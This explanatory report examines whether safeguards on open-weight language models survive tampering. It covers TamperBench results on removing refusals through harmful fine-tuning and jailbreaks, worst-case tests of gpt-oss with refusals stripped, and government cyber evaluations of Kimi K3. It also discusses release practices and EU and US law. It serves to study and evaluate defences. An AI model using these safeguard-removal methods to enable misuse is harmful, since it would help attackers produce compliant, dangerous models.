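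A language model graded the answers to harmful requests. It checked whether the tampered model had refused and how specific and convincing its answer was, then combined these into a harm score from 0 to 1. To measure usefulness, the researchers gave each model 560 questions on general knowledge and reasoning. They discarded any attack that lowered a model's score on these questions by more than a tenth of its original value, and reported the highest harm score among the rest.

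When the researchers removed the usefulness limit and looked only for the highest harm score, one form of fine-tuning cut an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's general score from 59 to 18 per cent. That model would comply with harmful requests but probably give poor help.

Even with the limit, every model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of the methods that used a jailbreak was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised the models' harm scores, but by less.

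TAR did best of the five defences in the worst case, lowering the highest harm score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before anyone tampered with it, the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on the general questions, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Its score was lower partly because it didn't always answer in the requested form, but it also got more questions wrong.

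A defence called CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful prompts in similar ways, kept the general score at about 45 per cent. After harmless fine-tuning, the average harm score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After deliberate attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. CRL may therefore be useful to a company that fine-tunes its own model, but there is little reason to expect it to protect against a determined attacker.

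The choice of grader affected how effective TAR appeared. With a second automatic grader, the TAR model's average score under deliberate attack was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The benefit looked much smaller when judged by the worst-case figure. Researchers can therefore disagree about the size of an effect even when they use the same test.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models with eight billion parameters each. Four of the defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability, yet attackers could still raise the average harm score to at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

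Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. They adjusted two of the defences to resist this attack, and one of them, Booster, then lowered the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer who ran only this test could have reported an excellent result. Under a full-strength attack, harm scores were at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

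The smallest models seemed safer mainly because they were less capable. After tampering, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for one with eight billion, although both refused about equally often. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, so greater size does not seem to protect a model.

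None of the refusal safeguards TamperBench tested withstood a competent search while keeping the model useful. TamperBench did not test models trained on filtered pretraining data, so its results don't settle whether that filtering lasts. Picking the highest of 40 noisy scores will overstate harm a little, for undefended models as well, but a real attacker could use more examples or more trials. In a separate experiment, increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harm scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

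### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Suppose that a future safeguard does better, and testers make $n$ attempts to remove it without success. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of success, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

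For 60 attempts this gives $p \approx 0.049$, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that an attempt of the same kind succeeds less than about 5 per cent of the time.

Attackers can try more than once, so the last column of the table shows how many attempts would give an attacker at least an even chance of success if the true rate equaled the upper bound.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Attempts an attacker would need for an even chance |
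|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 70 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 695 |

A 5 per cent upper bound on an attack's success rate is almost worthless if each attempt costs a few dollars, because an attacker can easily afford 14 independent attempts, which at that rate give about an even chance of at least one success. The bound is much more useful if each attempt takes a team of specialists three months.

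The assumption of independence often fails too. Before Qi and colleagues switched on shuffling, testers could have attacked the model protected by representation noising 60 times with the same settings and got the same result each time, learning no more than they would from one run. TamperBench's 40 trials aren't independent either, because the search program uses earlier results to choose later trials. This makes them more like a real attacker's attempts, but it also means the formula no longer applies.

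A more basic problem is that attackers choose their methods. Let $w_m$ be the share of the testers' attempts that use method $m$, and let $p_m$ be that method's chance of success. The testers measure an average, while an attacker who knows which method works best can simply use it:

$$p_{\text{test}} = \sum_m w_m\, p_m \qquad\qquad p_{\text{attacker}} = \max_m p_m$$

If the testers never tried a method, its $w_m$ is zero and it has no effect on $p_{\text{test}}$. Its success rate could be 100 per cent no matter how many times other methods have failed. More attempts with familiar methods won't reveal this, so testers would do better to spend some of their budget on new ones. Bringing in people who had no part in designing the defence also helps, because they are more likely to think of an attack that its designers overlooked.

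### Testing the model without its safeguards

A worst-case test avoids some of these problems because testers check whether the model stays below a danger threshold without the safeguard, instead of counting how often the safeguard holds. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

This kind of evidence depends less on guessing how future attackers will remove the safeguard, because different methods tend to produce a similar model, one that complies and knows roughly what it knew before. In TamperBench, the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced average harm scores between 0.76 and 0.84 and lowered the models' general score by at most a tenth. Once testers have a compliant model, a better way of removing refusals adds little to the danger.

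Testers can also tell when they have failed to remove the safeguard, because the model still refuses. In a worst-case test, a failed attack means the testers haven't finished, whereas in a durability test it counts as evidence for the safeguard, even if the attack was clumsy.

But testers can't easily tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. A model may score low because it is incapable, or because the testers used poor training data, gave it the wrong tools or prompted it badly. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning and repeated reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised, and that researchers understand this poorly for open-weight models. The result of a worst-case test therefore depends on the skill of the people who run it. They can leave a margin below the threshold to allow for what they missed, but nobody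 knows how large it should be.

Worst-case tests and durability tests also overlap when a model never learned the dangerous material. A worst-case test of such a model has to include a serious attempt to teach it that material, so the testers have to guess how much data and skill an attacker could bring, as they would in a durability test.

Whether safeguards last hardly matters for catastrophic misuse if the model stays well below the threshold without them. Only a durable safeguard could make it acceptable to release a model above the threshold, and the developer would need to trust the durability test.

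### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could check whether durability tests deserve that trust by comparing their predictions with what attackers later achieve. For example, the developer of a large model could publish its weights, a full description of its safeguard and an estimate that removing the safeguard would cost at least $1 million, including data and expert labour. The safeguard could cover a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge to avoid a dangerous release. Independent teams would then have a year to remove the safeguard for less, using any method, with a large prize for success.

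The teams would also attack an undefended copy that lacks the same ability. If they couldn't restore the ability in that copy either, their failure against the protected model would prove little. The protected model would also have to stay about as useful as an ordinary one, because a safeguard that ruins the model can pass this test and still be useless to a developer.

If the cheapest successful attacks cost about as much as developers predicted, across several safeguards and model families, regulators could reasonably rely on such tests for claims that a safeguard will withstand attacks within a stated budget for a limited period. If outsiders keep succeeding for a hundredth of the predicted cost, the sceptics are right, and developers should assume at release that someone will remove a model's safeguards.

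## Whether developers count safeguards when they decide to release weights

Developers release weights now, without waiting for evidence that durability tests can be trusted. The second dispute is whether they should base the decision to release on how dangerous the model is with its safeguards working or on how dangerous it is after someone has removed them.

The choice only matters for some models. Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be a model's dangerous capability with its safeguards, $D_{\text{off}}$ its capability without them, and $T$ the level at which the developer would refuse to publish. The two approaches conflict only when

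$$D_{\text{on}} < T \le D_{\text{off}}$$

A developer that publishes a model in this range is relying on the model's safeguards, even if the developer never says so. Telling whether a model is in this range requires measuring $D_{\text{off}}$.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a September 2025 opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. In August, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study that measured what the larger gpt-oss model could do once its refusals were removed.

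On a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent, so testing only the released model would not have revealed this ability.

OpenAI's researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals of them to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology or in hacking. They assumed an attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

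The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in experimental protocols, the planning of attacks, and troubleshooting. For the troubleshooting test, scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used that were not available online, and 12 experts answered the questions to set a human baseline. The altered model did well on written questions but fell short of experts at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

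They compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On the four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though on most tests another open model came close to the unaltered gpt-oss.

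The cyber tests consisted of puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated networks. Extra training raised scores on the professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well throughout. No model broke through a simulated network without hints. The released gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so OpenAI had no refusals to count as a safeguard.

OpenAI's framework calls a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the new results and concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It is less clear how far below High the model was. A month earlier, OpenAI had started treating another model, ChatGPT Agent,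 as High in biology, so a model that scores close to o3 may be only slightly below the threshold.

The Safety Advisory Group is part of OpenAI. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, helped run four more biology tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. The evaluation organisation METR also gave feedback on the study. But OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision, and Özcan and colleagues object that it did so under an internal framework without outside oversight.

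OpenAI also had little reason to count its data filtering as a safeguard. It had filtered out hazardous biology data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model that OpenAI trained without that reduction.

For the most severe harms, then, OpenAI gave removable safeguards no credit.

### What a comparison with other models can hide

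OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was, which is the safer error to make when deciding whether to release a model.

Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The researchers used fairly small training datasets and gave the model simple tools. They acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by retraining it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker could also benefit from repeated attempts. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk being noticed when attacking a live network.

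The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests as an upper bound on what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If attackers get much less than that in practice, the comparison understates the added risk.

Özcan and colleagues call the basis for OpenAI's decision "a moving target", noting that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's researchers advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases can add up. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. At that point, OpenAI would have to count safeguards or stop publishing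 weights.

### Meta's different answers

When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, it counted on guardrails that were separate from the weights and that it couldn't make anyone install. Its researchers found that the model complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26 per cent of the time in one test, and wrote that they expected deployers to add guardrails as a best practice. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* called this "wishful thinking", because the guardrails were an optional download.

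Meta's first safety framework listed fine-tuning, misuse filtering, blocking by location and staged release as examples of mitigations, according to a forum post on the *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. Filtering and location blocks work only on a hosted service. Under the current version, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta takes further measures if a model reaches the critical threshold and "cannot be mitigated". Meta says the same standards apply to its frontier models whether they are open or closed. For an open release, the assessment depends largely on whether Meta accepts mitigations that users can remove.

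Meta's August 2026 release of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, did not test whether the company counts safeguards when it decides to release weights. According to the model card on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, the model falls outside the definition of frontier AI in Meta's framework because it is generally weaker than Meta's Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

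Meta based its chemical and biological rating on Glimmer's capability. It gave Glimmer six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, along with its own tests of the obstacles that real attackers face. It concluded that Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open ones, so it was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta did not cite refusals as a reason. But it describes no test of a fine-tuned version in the card, so the scores may understate what an attacker could get from the model.

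This reasoning also depends on other companies' releases. Google's Gemma 4 had the highest score among the three models of similar size on four of the six tests, and Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 beat Glimmer on all six. If Google or Moonshot underestimated the danger of its own model, Meta repeats the mistake by comparing Glimmer with that model.

Meta didn't measure the other two risks directly. It inferred them from Muse Spark, a stronger model that had received the same ratings. If those ratings counted Meta's hosted protections, they would be much weaker evidence about a model that people run on their own computers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) does credit "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" with making the hosted release acceptable.

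Meta tested Glimmer for everyday harms with filters on its inputs and outputs, and it recommends that deployers add their own guardrails. Someone who runs the weights without such safeguards may therefore see worse behaviour than Meta found in its tests.

On 15 October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. The open version received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without surrounding guardrails, according to a PyTorch blog post cited in Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*. This training could help ordinary users, but Meta could count it as a safeguard against someone who fine-tunes the model only if it is hard to remove.

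Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta avoids relying on removable safeguards where they would matter most by keeping its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed, although it also has commercial reasons to do so.

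### Mistral, Moonshot and the others

Mistral, a French developer, offered Mistral Large 4 through its own service from 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, as it had promised. A hosted preview like this gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them for every user. Casper and colleagues list such staged releases among the main safeguards suited to open weights.

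According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral says the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it calls the highest measured rate among open models. Mistral also concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. This comes closest to openly counting a removable safeguard in a decision to release weights. The refusal rate is Mistral's own figure, and it means that the unaltered model let through about one malicious request in 29. It doesn't measure how much the model would help once someone had removed the refusals.

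The table compares how developers handled these questions. Where an entry reads "not checked", the developer may have published an answer in its own documents.

| Developer and model | Tested a version with safeguards removed? | Counted safeguards towards release? | Route for reports or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes, for biology and cyber | No, for those risks | Cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release |
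| Meta, Muse Glimmer | Not found in the model card | Not in the stated case on chemistry and biology; filters counted in tests of everyday harms | Feedback and bug reports through Hugging Face |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Not checked | Added safety training; its weight in the decision not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Not found in news.at's account | Apparently, for cyber misuse | Not found in news.at's account |
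| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked; a report about an earlier model went unanswered |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Nvidia, open models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but most risk management is still voluntary. Even with a framework, a company can therefore choose its own threshold for releasing weights, decide which safeguards count towards meeting it, and change either decision later.

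### What government tests add

Government evaluators can check some of what developers claim. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both tested several open-weight models.

UK AISI and CAISI ran their most useful test for this dispute before the weights were public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot therefore had hardly any safeguards on these tasks to take into account in its release decision.

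The release decision therefore depended on capability. K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploit development based on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model a month earlier, scored 24 per cent. K3 never managed to run any code the attacker chooses, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

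In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that rate were exact and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need seven attempts for an even chance of success. The network had no active defenders, though, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the attacker.

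These results support the objection that the release added risk beyond that of existing models, because K3 was clearly better at cyberattacks than the best earlier open model. The closed models scored higher, but the institutes had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

The K3 results are preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and K3's overall score came from a single benchmark. The institutes also couldn't download K3 and fine-tune it for hacking before the weights came out, so the scores are more likely to understate its potential than to exaggerate it. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes the British institute's plan to retest K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public.

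A developer that wanted its model to look unremarkable could choose the least flattering comparison, and results for other models show how much its claim can depend on the choice of test. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that open models were further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 got as far in the simulated network as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, even though that model wasn't among the best at cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models across all its tests.

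CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. They appeared to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than those of other Chinese open models. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are against prompts.

CAISI is not neutral in every comparison. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The joint British test gives some protection against bias, and publishing the methods lets others repeat the work. It would help more if the institutes tested American open-weight releases in the same way, before publication and with the safeguards removed.

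### Reports and corrections after release

When deciding whether to release open weights, a developer might count on fixing a safeguard later. This would require a way to receive reports of flaws, a repaired model, and users who switch to it.

Mindgard, the security company that got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, said it told Moonshot what it had found and heard nothing back. Moonshot also didn't reply to a request for comment from CBS News. It may have acted on the report privately, but neither Mindgard nor a business running Kimi 2.6 knows whether to expect a repair. The case concerns an older model and is not evidence about how Moonshot handled K3.

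Meta has a feedback page for Glimmer, but it is public, so attackers can also read about any new way around a safeguard posted there. A private address for security reports, with a promised response time, would be better for such findings.

A developer that corrects a model with open weights usually has to publish a second model alongside the first. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2, and the researchers who developed TAR, the hardening method, did it with their protected model. The TAR model gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, so even a user who wants the safer version may have good reason to keep the old one.

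A developer can reasonably promise its business customers future fixes, but it shouldn't count those fixes as a reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without them.

### What developers would have to disclose

Developers could end much of this dispute by saying, for each release, whether they would have published the same weights without any refusal training. OpenAI's study amounts to a yes for gpt-oss in biology and cyber. Mistral's statement about adapting its safeguards doesn't make clear whether it would have done so for Large 4.

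To support a yes, the developer would have to publish the altered model's scores, the threshold it used, and how much money, data and expertise its testers had. It should also report any comparison with other open models altered in the same way, and include a comparison with a fixed earlier date.

If the developer answered no, that would mean $D_{\text{on}} < T \le D_{\text{off}}$, and the developer should then give the public evidence that the safeguards can withstand a capable attacker. If its only evidence were a refusal rate, the sceptics' objection would apply in full.

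Some details would help attackers, so OpenAI described its training only in general terms. It also did not release the altered model. Developers could give the full methods to an outside evaluator and publish the scores, as long as the evaluator was free to disagree publicly with the decision to release the weights.

A dated public record would be enough to track corrections. It would show when someone reported a serious fault, when the developer replied, which version fixed it, and whether the developer still offered the old weights. Hosting companies could add when they switched to the new version. After a few years, people could judge from these records whether developers' promises to fix open-weight models should count at all in decisions to release the next one.

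## What the law expects when a fix can be removed or ignored

Most of what developers now disclose about open-weight models is voluntary. The third dispute is over what the law should require and who has to act when a safeguard fails on copies the developer doesn't control. Legislators can put duties on the developer before release, on people who change the model afterwards, or on businesses that run it. They can also let officials order a model off the market, but nobody knows who holds most of the copies, so officials can't send the order to everyone who has one.

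### Which open models the EU's safety duties cover

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can add other models that are as capable as the most advanced ones.

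Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence get a narrow exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are based abroad, appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers lose the exemption for charging for commercial use, or for collecting personal data from people who want access unless the data is used only for security.

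The Act's rules for ordinary general-purpose models contain no duty to build safeguards, so the waivers don't remove one. But the second waiver matters for accidental failures because, for example, a law firm that fine-tunes a small open model has no right under these rules to documentation that might help it decide which safety tests to repeat.

The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same safety duties as one that hosts it, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine either. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

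Some harmful uses involve models far below the 10²⁵ threshold, including the image generators that people alter to produce sexual images. The amended AI Act bans certain AI-made intimate imagery from 2 December 2026. How far the ban affects open weights depends on what it requires of general-purpose image generators. If it covers only systems offered for making such images, most general-purpose generators are outside it. If it also requires providers to have adequate safeguards, regulators will need to decide whether a filter that users can switch off, like Stable Diffusion's, counts as adequate.

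### The Code of Practice on fine-tuning attacks

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't say how durable a safeguard must be. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. Providers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model.

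This seems to bar developers that publish weights from relying on refusal training to contain a serious risk, since TamperBench found that no refusal defence it tested withstood a competent attack. But the Code doesn't set a minimum number of fine-tuning steps, an attacker's budget or a pass mark. A developer could call a safeguard "sufficiently robust" after a weak test, and the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, would have to argue that the test was too weak.

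Other parts of the Code are more demanding. Before release, signatories must decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case people circumvent or deactivate the safeguards or the tests missed some of the model's abilities. They must also send the AI Office a report that compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capability. A regulator could use this comparison to tell whether a release depends on removable safeguards. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the developer's justification. A cheap new way to remove the safeguards is an obvious candidate.

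After release, signatories must monitor the model and give enough outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. An exception applies if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model. Suggested monitoring includes watching software repositories and public forums, which a developer can do even when it can't see how people use their private copies. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) read the Code as steering developers of open weights towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring after release is so difficult.

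The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them, but it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The exemption makes sense as a rule about theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But it also means that one developer's poor decision to release a model can reduce the security duties of every company with a weaker model.

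The European Commission's list of signatories includes Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which publish many of the most widely used open weights. Those four still have to comply with the Act if their models have systemic risk, but they can show compliance in another way.

### What a recall can mean for downloaded weights

If the Commission thinks a model is too dangerous, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, the Commission can ask for risk reduction only if it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The AI Office may hold talks with the provider before a request is made, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make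 the offer binding. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Recalling a system means taking any measure that aims to get it back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. If regulators apply the same meaning to models, a provider would have to try to disable the copies but might not have to succeed.

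To recall an open-weight model, its provider could delete its own uploads, switch off its hosted version, ask download sites to remove other people's copies and write to the business customers it knows about. Hosting companies and large deployers would probably cooperate, so a recall could end much of the model's ordinary use. It would do little to stop people with private copies, who would receive no notice and would not be breaking the order, because Article 93 applies to providers.

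A provider may not be able to withdraw permission to use the weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants copyright permission irrevocably. Stricter licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited it.

The Commission's powers work much better before publication, when it can stop a release by dealing with one company. Mistral hosted Large 4 for 23 days before it published the weights. If a serious fault had appeared during that time, a request to withdraw the model could have been almost fully effective, while the same request a day after publication would mostly have affected future downloads.

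### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible

A regulator might prefer to hold the person who removed the safeguards responsible. The AI Act allows this in principle, because a downstream modifier (someone other than the original developer who changes a released model) can become the provider of the changed version. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

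The guidelines turn this into a test based on computing. A modifier normally becomes a provider if

$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

where $C_{\text{mod}}$ is the computing used to train the modification and $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the computing used to train the original model.

Removing safeguards takes nowhere near that much. The computing needed to train all of a model's weights is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the two amounts of text give a fair estimate of the ratio. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model that its developers had trained on 550 billion:

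$$\frac{305 \times 10^{6}}{550 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00055$$

That is about 0.055 per cent of the original training, or one six-hundredth of what the test requires. Someone who removes refusals by editing the weights directly does no training.

Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original developer used. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that they should then use a third of the systemic-risk threshold if the original model has systemic risk:

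$$\frac{1}{3} \times 10^{25} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

If a high-end graphics processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $5 an hour, reaching the threshold would take about 2.3 million processor-hours and cost nearly $12 million. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that an attack on a filtered model would cost less than $100.

The Commission had a good reason to set the threshold high. Many people modify open models, and most of them are doing nothing dangerous. The Manhattan Institute counted more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen. The duties are also heavy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that someone who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on every systemic-risk duty, including notifying the Commission. Modifiers of ordinary general-purpose models only have to document their own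 changes. Few small companies would fine-tune a large model if doing so always brought the full duties.

But the computing test is a poor guide to how much danger a change adds, because it measures how much computing the change used. A company could spend millions making a model better at Finnish without making it more dangerous, while someone else could strip the model's refusals in ten minutes. Stripping the refusals arguably makes a significant difference to systemic risk, which is what matters under the guidelines. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and says each case needs its own assessment, so it could try to treat the person who stripped the refusals as a provider. It would be arguing against its own numerical test, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

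The gap widens when several people split the work. One person can remove the refusals, another add biological data, and a third combine the results. Each may use a tiny fraction of the computing used for the original model, and the test has no rule for adding up the work of people who don't know each other.

### Liability for updates that nobody installs

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals more directly with post-release fixes. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

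Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability if the defect arose after the product left its hands. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by updates, or by a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe, if the manufacturer controls them. But the directive's recitals say the manufacturer isn't liable on this basis when supplying or installing the update is outside its control, such as when the owner doesn't install it.

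If a company sells a chatbot built on an open-weight model and hosts the chatbot itself, it controls whether the safety patch is installed, and failing to install it could count as a defect. If customers run the software themselves and ignore the patch, the company has a good defence. The directive therefore encourages companies to offer patches but makes no one responsible for the copies that never receive them.

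The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it normally wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model for free. A manufacturer that builds the hobbyist's model into a commercial product is still liable for that product, so it has a reason to test the model first. It is harder to say whether a large company is acting commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, and courts will probably have to decide.

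Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. Liability depends on the change and its effects, not on a computing threshold, so it could apply to someone the AI Act's test doesn't cover. But the directive only lets individuals claim compensation after harm has happened, and a claim against an anonymous uploader is worth very little.

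### What American states require

No US federal statute sets safety duties for open weights. States have acted first, and the main template has been California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model before deploying it, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

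The law has no general exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a covered developer has to publish its assessment before it publishes the weights. The developer doesn't have to show that its safeguards will last, so it can comply by accurately describing a safeguard that anyone can remove. The state has no power to block the release.

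SB 53 also covers few of the people likely to modify a model, because it applies only to developers whose own computing meets the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That threshold excludes many original developers too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the Chinese models trained with the most computing used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If so, the EU's presumption of systemic risk covers the largest Chinese models but California's law covers none of them, even though Chinese models are among the strongest with open weights.

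New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. These laws mostly require developers to explain what they are doing. That would help outsiders judge whether a release depends on removable safeguards, but developers still decide whether to release the model.

California nearly adopted a stricter approach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The duty would have covered the original model and modified versions only while the developer controlled them. This limit spared developers an impossible task, but it also excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

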